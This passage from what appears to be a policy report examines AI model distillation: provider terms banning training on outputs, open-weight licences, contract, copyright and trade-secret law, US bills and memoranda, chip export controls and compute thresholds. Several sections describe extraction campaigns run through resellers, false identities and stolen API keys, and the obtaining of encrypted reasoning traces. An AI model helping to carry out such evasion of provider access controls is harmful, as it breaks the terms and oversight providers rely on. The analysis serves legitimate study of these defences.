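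The account test in the earlier example wrongly flagged about 100,000 ordinary customers. If the provider answered these customers using antidistillation sampling at the strength Li and colleagues tested, the share of wrong answers on school-level word problems would rise from about 9% to 28%. The customers wouldn't be told, and would probably conclude that the model wasn't very good, whereas a customer whose account is closed knows about it and can complain.

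## Terms of use, licences and intellectual property

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all prohibit customers from training competing models on their outputs. A provider can enforce this rule by closing accounts, without going to court. Winning damages or stopping people from using a finished student model is much harder, because the rule binds only those who agreed to it and providers usually give customers any rights they have in the outputs.

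### What the providers forbid

Individual ChatGPT users accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), and developers who use Gemini accept Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026). Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also ban unapproved resale and helping anyone else do what the terms forbid. SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI) now issues xAI's terms, and the enterprise version of its *Terms of Service* (2026) is the strictest of these documents because it covers any AI system, even one that doesn't compete with Grok.

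| Provider | What the customer may not do | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "develop models that compete with OpenAI" | For businesses, in-house classifiers and OpenAI's own fine-tuning service |
| Google | "develop models that compete with the Services" | None in these terms |
| Anthropic | "train competing AI models" | With Anthropic's permission |
| SpaceXSI | "train any foundation models, large language models, or other artificial intelligence systems" | Whatever the customer's order form permits |

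OpenAI's agreement of May 2025 made exceptions for businesses, letting customers train models that mainly sort or classify data, provided they didn't distribute or sell them. A newer agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. In November, AsiaOne reported that OpenAI's restriction still had exceptions.

It isn't always clear which models count as competitors. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, a help page, allows tools for sentiment analysis, summarisation and search, but not general-purpose chatbots. It also prohibits "Using Outputs as training targets for models", which is hard to reconcile with the permitted uses. Someone who has Claude label product reviews as positive or negative, then trains a classifier on the labels, is using Claude's outputs as training targets.

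OpenAI and Anthropic also word their bans differently, which could matter in court. OpenAI restricts what customers do with the output, while Anthropic's contract forbids them to "access the Services" to build a competitor. Suppose a company collects Claude's answers for customer support and decides a year later to train a chatbot on them. Wording like OpenAI's would clearly cover this, but under Anthropic's the company could argue that it never accessed Claude for the forbidden purpose. Anthropic's help page says the ban covers the use of outputs, but a help page may not carry the same weight as the contract.

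### Open-weight teachers

A developer can avoid all these terms by choosing an open-weight teacher. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a short standard licence that permits almost any use, and stated that people may distil it to train other models. Some other developers of open-weight models set conditions.

| Teacher | Licence | Training other models on its outputs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | Allowed |
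| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | Apache 2.0 | No restriction in the licence |
| Llama 2 | Meta's own | Banned, except to improve Llama 2 itself |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.3 | Meta's own | Allowed, but the name of a published student must begin with "Llama" |
| Gemma 3 | Google's own | Allowed, but a student trained to perform like Gemma must carry Google's restrictions on use |
| Grok 2 | xAI's own | Banned for general-purpose models, except when fine-tuning xAI's own |

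Someone who runs R1 on their own hardware and trains a student on its solutions has no API agreement. A developer who rents R1 from a hosting company has to accept the host's terms, but can move to another host. Anyone who uses a published collection of R1's traces, as Luo and colleagues did, doesn't need to run the model.

The licence for the student's starting model still applies after distillation. DeepSeek made its 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter students by fine-tuning Llama models, so they remain subject to Meta's conditions even though R1's licence imposes hardly any.

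A restrictive licence may also be hard to enforce against people who only see the outputs. xAI's ban covers outputs and "generated data" as well as the weights. The consumer version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) applies the Grok 2 licence to Grokipedia, the company's online encyclopaedia. But a program can collect web pages for pre-training without anyone clicking "I agree", and SpaceXSI would have to show that the program's owner had accepted the licence or infringed a copyright.

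### Suing for breach of contract

Distillation is not in itself illegal, AsiaOne reports. According to Toner's (2026) *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have treated the reported distillation campaigns as breaches of their terms. Toner heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

To win damages for breach of contract, a provider has to show that the defendant agreed to the terms and broke them, and that the breach caused a loss. If a reseller opened the accounts under invented names, the provider first has to connect those accounts to the laboratory. It then has to prove that the laboratory trained a competing model on the answers, since a business might send the same requests for other reasons. A watermark in the answers that was still detectable in the student model would help prove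 this.

The provider's loss is even harder to prove. The provider would have to estimate how many customers it lost because the student model was trained on its model's outputs, and how many would have left anyway for another cheap model.

Anthropic's own contract makes this worse by excluding lost profits and capping each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A customer who bought a training set the size of DeepSeek's from Fable 5.2 would have paid about $172,000 and would owe at most about the same again, which a distiller could treat as a modest extra cost.

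California law governs Anthropic's contracts with customers outside Europe, and it may not allow such a limit if the harm was deliberate. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury, though it can limit them for an ordinary breach. Anthropic would therefore have a strong reason to prove fraud as well as breach of contract. OpenAI could claim more under its May 2025 agreement, which let it seek lost profits from a customer who broke the rules on using its outputs and didn't cap damages for wilful misconduct.

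A court may also refuse to enforce terms that give a company control over text it doesn't own. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data, which collects and sells public web data. One reason was that X was trying to create a private version of copyright over its users' posts. A model provider has a better case than X did, because a distiller gets its text through an account rather than from public pages. But the provider faces a similar objection if it has given up ownership of the text.

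A provider that wins against a defendant in China still has to collect any damages. Anthropic sends most disputes with customers outside Europe to arbitration in San Francisco. This may help, because China has joined an international convention that requires its courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with some exceptions. China has no equivalent treaty with the United States for court judgments, so SpaceXSI, which relies on courts in Texas, could find it harder to collect from a Chinese company.

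Anthropic and OpenAI can also ask a court to order an end to unauthorised use. Such an order could help against a company with staff or property in the United States, but it can't recall copies of a student model that people have already downloaded. The contract is most useful to a provider before any lawsuit, because it allows the provider to demand identification and suspend a suspected distiller.

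### Who owns an AI's answer

Copyright would be a more powerful claim, because people can infringe it without having signed anything. But US copyright protects only works with a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025, in a case where Stephen Thaler had listed a machine as the sole author of a picture. If Claude solves a mathematics problem for a customer, it is difficult to identify a human author of the solution.

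If a model's output has an author, it is more likely to be the customer than the provider. In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court decided that copyright protected an AI-generated image and that the author was the person who had chosen the prompts and settings. If a provider sued a Chinese laboratory in China, the court could therefore recognise copyright in the text but decide that it belonged to the laboratory.

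The providers have also given up most of the rights they might have had in their models' output. OpenAI transfers its rights, "if any", to the customer. Google tells its customers that it won't claim ownership. Anthropic makes the transfer depend on the customer's compliance with its terms, so it could argue that it keeps its rights when a customer uses Claude to train a competing model. That argument would help only if Anthropic had rights in the output before the transfer.

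Even if the provider owned a copyright, it would protect the wording of a solution, not the method. A student model that learns from a million traces to check its algebra may never reproduce a sentence from any of them. The provider would have to sue over the copies the developer made for training, and the developer could reply that the copying was fair use, which US law allows without the owner's permission.

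Two American rulings from 2025 suggest how courts might treat that defence. In June, a California judge decided that Anthropic's use of books to train Claude was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

In the other case, a Delaware court had ruled in February that Ross Intelligence infringed copyright by training a legal search tool on summaries written by the editors of Westlaw, a legal search service. The court rejected the fair use defence, largely because Ross was building a competitor to Westlaw. Ross appealed.

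The Ross case is closer to distillation because the defendant used a rival's material to compete with that rival. However, human editors wrote Westlaw's summaries, whereas a reasoning trace has no human author. A provider that relied on the ruling would also be arguing for a narrower view of fair use than AI companies need when authors sue them.

### Whether a sold answer can be secret

US trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it isn't generally known, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Model outputs that anyone can buy don't fit that description well. In their contracts, Anthropic and SpaceXSI classify outputs as the customer's confidential information. The law also allows people to buy a product and work out how it was made, although providers forbid this in their terms.

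A hidden reasoning trace is a better candidate for trade secret protection than output shown to users. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning and says some laboratories obtained it anyway. If a laboratory got the full text by deceiving Anthropic, the company could argue that it had kept the trace secret and that the laboratory had used improper means.

Toner suggests a broader theory, under which a court could treat distillation as acquiring trade secrets by improper means if it lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data. An American appeals court accepted a related argument in 2020, in a case about Compulife, which sells life insurance quotes. A competitor used a program to collect tens of millions of quotes from Compulife's public website. The court held that taking so many could be improper, even though anyone could look up an individual quote.

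A provider would have to stretch that reasoning to cover distillation. Compulife's competitor had copied a large part of an actual database, whereas a student model has its own weights, trained on text that the provider's model generated on request. The provider would have a stronger claim if it had used much the same traces to train its own models.

Trade-secret cases are much easier to prove when someone takes internal files. In January 2026, Linwei Ding became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act, as Toner recounts. While working at Google, Ding had taken confidential documents, many of them about the company's AI chips. Prosecutors could point to particular documents that Google had kept from the public, which they couldn't do with millions of answers that a model gave to a paying customer.

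### False identities and stolen keys

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers access to a computer without authorisation. It probably doesn't cover a customer who opens an account honestly and then uses the model's outputs to train a competing model. In 2021, the US Supreme Court ruled that a police officer hadn't broken this law when he took money to search a police database, because he was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose.

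A reseller that uses stolen API keys is in a much weaker position, since nobody with the right to grant access has done so. Accounts opened under false identities are harder to classify, because the provider did grant access but might have refused if it had known who was asking. In 2016, an appeals court ruled against Power Ventures, a company that kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its IP address. A laboratory that returned under new names after a ban would be in a similar situation.

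A reseller that lied to get its accounts might also have committed fraud, even if it paid in full. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld fraud convictions over a contract that a painting company had won by lying about its suppliers. The Court held that prosecutors didn't have to show that the company meant to cause its customer a financial loss. But the company had obtained money, and a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that a reseller's access to a model also counts as property.

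These laws can punish someone for how they obtained the text, regardless of how they used it. They are less useful against a laboratory that bought the text from someone else.

### Following one conversation to a published student

Suppose a programmer in Singapore buys access to Claude from a reseller and uses it to fix some software. The reseller secretly saves the exchanges and sells them to a laboratory, which trains a student model on them and publishes the weights. A start-up then builds a product on that model.

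| Who | What they agreed to | Anthropic's best claim |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer | The reseller's terms, which probably leave out Anthropic's ban | None, because the programmer didn't train anything |
| The reseller | Anthropic's terms, when it opened the accounts | Breach of contract, and fraud if it gave a false identity |
| The laboratory | Its purchase contract with the reseller | Inducing the reseller's breach, or perhaps taking trade secrets |
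| The start-up | The student's licence | Probably none |

An authorised seller would bind the programmer to the ban. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* includes the ban in the terms for customers who use Claude through Amazon. SpaceXSI requires its business customers to impose equally protective terms on their own users, with whom SpaceXSI has no direct contract. A covert reseller has little reason to impose such terms. Whether it does makes no difference in this example, because the programmer keeps to the rules and is arguably a victim of the reseller, which has sold their private work.

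The reseller is clearly in breach of Anthropic's terms. But it may be a shell company with no assets, in which case Anthropic could sue it and recover nothing.

Anthropic would rather sue the laboratory, but the laboratory never agreed to Anthropic's terms. Hartford's *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* likewise argues that a user owns the output they get from OpenAI and can publish it under an open licence, and that OpenAI's restrictions don't bind whoever uses the data next. This is a blogger's interpretation, not a ruling, but it fits the general principle that a contract binds only the parties to it.

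If the exchanges had come from GPT, the laboratory might not be in breach even if it had its own OpenAI account. In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI restricted how a customer could use "Output", but didn't count answers generated for other users as that customer's output.

Anthropic could still accuse the laboratory of inducing the reseller to break its contract. It would have to prove that the laboratory knew about the contract and meant to cause the breach. It could realistically prove this if the laboratory had sent the reseller a list of problems for Claude to solve, or secretly owned the reseller, as Anthropic alleges of MiniMax. Proving it would be much harder if the laboratory had bought a mixed collection of conversations from a data vendor without asking where they came from.

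Anthropic has almost no claim left once the start-up downloads the student model, because the start-up has had no dealings with Anthropic and the model's file contains none of Claude's weights. A government could still intervene, but Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) warns that blocking sanctions on Chinese laboratories would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on those laboratories' permissively licensed models.

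### The charge of a double standard

Critics say that AI companies trained their models on other people's work without asking, and now forbid others to train on theirs. Rights holders continue to sue. Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says* reports that the owners of 274 songs that Presley recorded want nearly $50 million from Anthropic, alleging that it used the lyrics as training data. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports that two publishers and a group of authors have brought three lawsuits alleging that the companies behind Grok trained it on pirated books. The courts may reject these claims.

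In June 2025, the social network X, then owned by xAI, banned developers from training large AI models on its content. Vidonne (2025), in *X ban using its content or API*, suggests that X probably wanted to keep its users' posts for its own models.

Anthropic justifies its ban by saying that customers who train competing models are using its infrastructure and investment against it, and that those models won't have Claude's safety measures or Anthropic's monitoring.

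A songwriter could make the first complaint about Anthropic. The company could reasonably answer that its customers accepted a contract before they received the text, whereas people who buy a songbook don't have to promise not to train a model on it. But this answer doesn't excuse the use of pirated books, and it suggests that anyone may train on Claude's answers once a customer has posted them online.

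The safety argument only partly supports the rule. Without safeguards, general-purpose models are probably more dangerous than tools that sort reviews, so a ban on competitors covers many of the riskier cases. But the ban also applies to competitors with excellent safeguards, and if safety were Anthropic's main concern, it could have made safeguards a condition of permission.

The bans may also hold back research. Toner told senators that people largely accept distillation by academics as legitimate if it isn't meant to compete commercially. But the providers' terms contain no general exception for research. Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1 on Gemini's traces and published it, and it is unclear whether a free 32-billion-parameter model competes with Google's products. Academics are relying on the providers' tolerance, which a provider could withdraw from anyone whose findings it disliked.

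The restrictions bar new companies from training a general-purpose model on text from these leading closed models without permission, while the providers can freely distil their own. Anthropic defends its policy as standard practice across the industry, but a standard policy makes it harder for a newcomer to find a provider with looser terms. Open-weight teachers such as R1 reduce the problem without removing it, because the best closed models are still stronger. The restrictions mainly burden companies that obey them, since a laboratory willing to buy Claude's text from resellers can learn from a stronger teacher than a European start-up that respects Anthropic's terms.

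## Government measures on distillation, chips and training compute

A government can act against a laboratory that never accepted a contract and so isn't bound by one. It can freeze the laboratory's property, block its access to chips, or impose legal duties on any developer that uses enough computing power. By early December 2026, the US government had accused Chinese companies of distillation many times but hadn't sanctioned any of them for it. Its export controls on chips, which predate the dispute, were probably putting more pressure on them.

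### A memorandum and a bill

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, sent the heads of federal departments a memorandum known as NSTM-4. He accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems" (quoted in Just Security). According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, he acknowledged that the resulting models don't fully replicate the originals, but warned that they perform comparably on some benchmarks at lower cost. The memorandum doesn't name any company (Defense One, 2026).

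Kratsios made four commitments, none of which was a penalty. The government would tell American AI companies what it knew about the campaigns, help the companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

The government has since acted on some of the commitments. Just Security reports that on April 24 the State Department told its diplomats to warn other countries about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. A presidential memorandum in June directed officials, including the head of the NSA, to work with companies on protecting their models, and Government Executive (2026) reported that distillation was one of the concerns. Johnson (2026) reported that in July a senior White House official publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory followed in September.

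Accountability has been limited to public accusations. As of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). American companies need a licence to export to anyone on this list. Diplomacy may partly explain why the government has held back. In April, an expert named Chan told the Associated Press that Trump might not want to upset Xi Jinping before a state visit planned for May (O'Brien, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*).

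H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, would set deadlines. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on April 15, 2026.

| Deadline after the bill becomes law | What officials must or may do |
|---|---|
| 180 days | Determine which foreign entities have carried out "model extraction attacks" or supplied fraudulent accounts |
| 210 days | Report to Congress, and publish advice on detecting and preventing extraction |
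| 210 days | Vote on whether to add the entities to the Entity List |
| None | Publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" |
| None, at the president's discretion | Freeze the entities' property in the United States |

Just Security, which favours sanctions, says the report to Congress could be especially useful because the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any one laboratory. A government assessment would draw on more than the providers' evidence, although officials could put part of the assessment in a classified annex.

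The bill defines a model extraction attack as unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The extraction must also involve getting around an access control, using fraudulent credentials, or breaking terms that forbid such training. A company that opened an account honestly and paid its bills could therefore still commit such an attack by breaking the terms alone.

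The bill's term "entity of concern" covers organisations based in or controlled from China, Russia and some other countries, and any other foreigner who carries out an extraction attack. A start-up in Paris that trained a chatbot on Claude's answers could therefore end up on the public list for breaching Anthropic's terms.

Critics object to this reliance on private contracts, which vary between providers and change often. The Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) describes a proposal to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. This narrower definition would still cover most of the campaigns that Anthropic describes, since they relied on false accounts, and it would leave the Paris start-up's case to the ordinary courts. The critics also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence against everyone it lists, because otherwise it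 might just repeat what AI companies had told it.

The definition may also be too narrow, because it depends on "querying" a model. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which a company can do without querying the model itself. The bill separately covers anyone who knowingly provides accounts to people in banned locations, but a vendor that sells only transcripts doesn't provide accounts. SenseTime and its vendors could argue that neither definition applies to them.

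The Entity List vote also seems to have a gap. As introduced, the bill limits the vote to extraction after the government finishes its first assessment. The vote is due 30 days after that assessment, so officials could consider only about a month of conduct, which would exclude the 2026 campaigns. The president could still impose sanctions for those campaigns.

Being on the Entity List might not change much anyway. Zhipu is already on it, according to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, yet it still distilled Claude this year, if Anthropic's account is right. A listing makes it harder for a company to buy American hardware, but doesn't stop it from buying model-generated text through a reseller. Blocking sanctions would hurt more because they would cut a laboratory off from American banks, cloud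 companies and customers.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on April 22, but Congress hadn't enacted it by early December. In June, Huizenga tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. His amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have given the bill its own division of the defence act and put the Commerce Department in charge of the assessment instead of the State Department. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to pass the bill in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. The December 8 draft of the defence act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has nine divisions and none is named after the bill, so anything that survived would have to be inside another division.

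In October, Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides proposed a milder measure, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have NIST, the government's standards agency, write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack in a way that distinguishes it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on, as Johnson (2026) explains in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

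### What competitors may tell each other

A reseller that loses its accounts at Anthropic can open new ones at Google. If Anthropic told Google which payment methods and IP addresses the reseller had used, Google could find it sooner. But the two companies compete, and American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, where they can exchange such information. Just Security cites an April Bloomberg report that they were sharing little about distillation because they weren't sure what the law allowed. Narrow sharing would probably be legal, according to Just Security. A court would apply the "rule of reason", weighing the arrangement's benefits against its harm to competition. The outcome would depend on the facts of each case, so a cautious company lawyer may prefer to share nothing.

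Companies also worried that antitrust law might stop them from sharing information about ordinary hacking. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that antitrust law shouldn't prevent legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Congress then protected such sharing in a 2015 law, which was due to expire on September 30, 2026. The Just Security author's employer has asked the two agencies for a similar statement on distillation, and the author wants Congress to follow it with a law.

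H.R. 8283 would create a confidential channel between each company and the Commerce Department, but not among the companies, so it doesn't settle whether they can coordinate without antitrust risk. Kratsios promised in a White House memorandum to help them coordinate, but the memorandum doesn't protect them from antitrust suits.

Legal caution is justified here. Sharing a list of stolen credit cards doesn't harm competition, but sharing a list of customers who seem to be building a rival chatbot could, because the companies sharing it would compete with that chatbot. Shared blacklists would also make mistakes more harmful. A business that one provider mistakes for a reseller can now switch to another, but if all the leading providers acted on the same list, it could lose access to every frontier model at once. A safe rule would let companies share technical evidence of fraud, with each deciding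 for itself whom to ban.

### What China encourages and what it threatens

Chinese policy encourages distillation and also promotes open-weight models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's joint report, China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have written about the "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" that cheap exports can create. The chairmen of the two committees behind the report are campaigning for tougher measures against China, so its conclusions warrant some caution, but the quoted phrases come from Chinese documents.

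A Chinese factory can distil DeepSeek's models for its own use without deceiving anyone. This leaves some room for an agreement, since China could keep using distillation and still act against resellers that use false identities.

China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures if the United States acts on its accusations against China, but has not specified them. China also opposes the chip controls. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's response to a plan to add three China-focused measures to the defence bill.

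The House committees note reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Under such a countermeasure, users would keep the weights they had already downloaded but might not get the next version. American developers that distill from Chinese models, as Thinking Machines Lab did, would also lose future teacher models.

### How many chips distillation takes

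Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Supporters of action on distillation see distillation as a way around these controls. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses H.R. 8283, argues that China exploits a loophole by distilling closed American models instead of training its own. Anthropic argued in February that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips, so the controls still limit it.

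We can test both arguments with a standard estimate of training compute:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

*N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. In training, each parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations per token when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the software works out how to change the weights. Writing text requires only the prediction step, so writing *D* tokens takes about 2*ND* operations.

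Training a 32-billion-parameter student on a set the size of DeepSeek's, with three passes through 4.3 billion tokens, takes 6 × 32 billion × 12.9 billion, or about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations. In a much larger hypothetical case, a laboratory turns all 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba into training text, with 2,000 tokens from each. Training a student that uses 100 billion parameters per token on one pass through that text would take about 1.8 × 10²³ operations. The table assumes that each chip performs 300 trillion operations a second, roughly what DeepSeek got from its H800s.

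| Job | Operations | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student | 2.5 × 10²¹ | About 2 hours |
| Fine-tuning the larger student on Alibaba's exchanges | 1.8 × 10²³ | About a week |
| Pre-training DeepSeek-V3-Base, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, on 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About four months |

(The first job works out at 2,300 chip-hours, less than half the earlier estimate based on s1. The s1 researchers went through their examples more often and got less work out of each chip.)

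Fine-tuning on copied text therefore needs few chips by a frontier laboratory's standards. Anyone who can pre-train a large model has more than enough chips for it, and a small group could train the 32-billion-parameter student on ten chips in about ten days. This supports the first argument. Distillation also reduces the number of chips a laboratory needs for reinforcement learning, since Alibaba got better results from distillation than from reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU hours. The provider's chips generate the text, so a Chinese customer of a reseller uses American hardware that it couldn't import.

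The second argument holds for nearly everything else. Pre-training a strong base model takes months on these assumptions. The laboratory also needs chips to serve its customers and to improve its model beyond the teacher's abilities through reinforcement learning. Chip controls can do little to prevent the copying, but they can limit how good a base model the laboratory starts from and how many people it can serve afterwards.

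Because of this link, the think tank IAPS called for the White House to supplement NSTM-4 with measures on access to advanced chips and with specific ways of holding distillers to account. It made the recommendation in *AI Distillation Attacks*, a follow-up to a memo it published in March.

### The November rule on rented chips

Chinese companies have been able to use chips they can't import by renting them in other countries' data centres. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop this, which took effect on November 19, 2026. The bureau explained in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted controls on remote use to match those on physical shipments.

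Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), adds that shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need licences, because officials think chips might be passed on from there. Qualifying American-owned customers in those five countries are exempt.

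It's too early to see how the rule affects new models, but one Chinese laboratory, Moonshot, apparently expects it to hurt. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips. Anthropic and the White House both describe Moonshot as one of the heaviest distillers, so the expected delay suggests that text copied from other models can't replace chips.

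This is the best evidence so far that the controls are still a constraint, but it is an anonymous forecast. It also describes a complete loss of access, whereas the rule requires licences, which officials can grant. A company may have reason to exaggerate the damage to get the controls lifted, or to understate it to reassure investors.

Moonshot's reported worry also bears on Harrigan's account of Chinese strategy. Harrigan told Johnson that China may be choosing to stay six to 12 months behind and copy American models for "5 to 10% of the spend", so that it can overtake them when the American market falters. The article gives no source for the percentage. Laboratories short of chips would also spend less and lag behind, but not by choice. If Moonshot really expects to slow down that much without rented chips, a chip shortage seems the better explanation, at least for Moonshot.

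The rule leaves several routes open. It doesn't affect chips already in China. Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that people smuggle computers containing the company's chips into the country, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. A laboratory that buys Claude's text from a reseller isn't renting chips. A data centre's owner may never consider a small fine-tuning job "significant".

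Congress may go further. Faisal reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed has agreed to attach three chip bills to the defence act. One would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote use. Another would require the Commerce Department to have exporters track chips after they leave the country, and the third would restrict chipmaking machines.

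Tighter chip controls could also increase unauthorized distillation, because a laboratory with fewer chips for its own reinforcement learning benefits more from each solution it copies from another developer's model. A government that restricts chips therefore has more reason to help providers find resellers of model access, even though neither measure depends on the other.

### Rules that start at a compute threshold

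Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, try to reduce them, and report serious incidents. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, which is earlier than they can test the model's abilities.

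A student can fall well below the threshold because much of the computing behind its abilities was used to train the teacher. Under recital 111 of the Act, pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning all count towards the total, so a developer has to include the computing used to generate the teacher's solutions but, on a natural reading, not the computing used to train the teacher.

The estimate below is for the 32-billion-parameter student. It assumes that R1 made four attempts for every solution the developer kept, and that the student's base model, Qwen2.5-32B, trained on 18 trillion tokens, the figure Alibaba gives for the Qwen2.5 family.

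| What the developer counts | Operations | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the student's base model | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 35% |
| Having R1 write the solutions | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 0.013% |
| Fine-tuning the student on them | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 0.025% |

Distillation greatly improved this model's reasoning scores but increased its total compute by only about 0.1 percent. Counting the synthetic data makes almost no difference, because generating text takes far less compute than pre-training. R1 may be below the threshold, because pre-training its base model took only about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If the teacher is a closed model, its customer can't calculate how much compute the text took to generate, because the provider doesn't disclose the model's parameter count.

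Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, anyone who modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Almost nobody who distils an open-weight model will reach that threshold. For Qwen2.5-32B, it would be about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, some 300 times as many as this distillation used. A developer would have to fine-tune the model on about six trillion tokens, which would cost $240 million at Fable 5.2's price.

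The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities or its number of users. This suits distilled models better than the threshold does, but somebody has to test the model first, and people may have downloaded it by then.

New York's legislature tried to deal with distillation directly. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered any model made by distilling one of those, if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The lower limit would have kept students and small companies out of the law, but it would also have left out the R1 students, which cost perhaps $11,000 each to fine-tune. (Governor Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing changes that brought it closer to California's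 law, which uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.)

Adding the teacher's compute to the student's total wouldn't work well either. Most recent models have trained on web pages that include other models' answers, so nearly all of their totals would include some of OpenAI's compute, and nobody could say how much. A compute threshold still helps identify the few companies that train the most expensive models from scratch. Regulators would learn more about a distilled model by testing what it can do and requiring its developer to disclose the teacher.

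### Withholding a model or vetting its users

A developer can avoid most of these problems by not selling the model's answers to the public. Anthropic takes this approach with its Mythos models and says it has seen no attempts to distil them.

A laboratory that bribed or hacked one approved customer might still avoid attention by sending few requests. Vetting also has to cover each customer's staff and suppliers, which gets harder as the number of approved customers grows.

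Restricting a model doesn't stop others from developing the same abilities. The House Homeland Security Committee's joint report cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees don't name the developer, and its finding covers only one kind of work. But if the finding is right, someone who couldn't get approval for Mythos Preview in the spring could download a model with a similar ability in the autumn and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

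Anthropic's restriction may still have been worthwhile, because five months is long enough to find and repair many security flaws. The benefit depends on who gets access during the delay. In late September and early October, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model. Attackers can use open-weight models without anyone's approval, while a bank left off a restricted model's access list may have to defend itself with weaker tools than it would like. Large American companies will get on such a list more easily than small or foreign ones.

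Narrow access is also expensive for the developer. In the earlier example, a new model earned $1 billion a month until a cheap alternative caught up. If approved customers brought in only a tenth of that, each month of restriction would cost $900 million. To make up the loss, each month of restriction would have to delay the competitor by about 27 days. That could happen only if the competitor depended almost entirely on distilling this one model, but the evidence suggests distillation is only part of how followers catch up.

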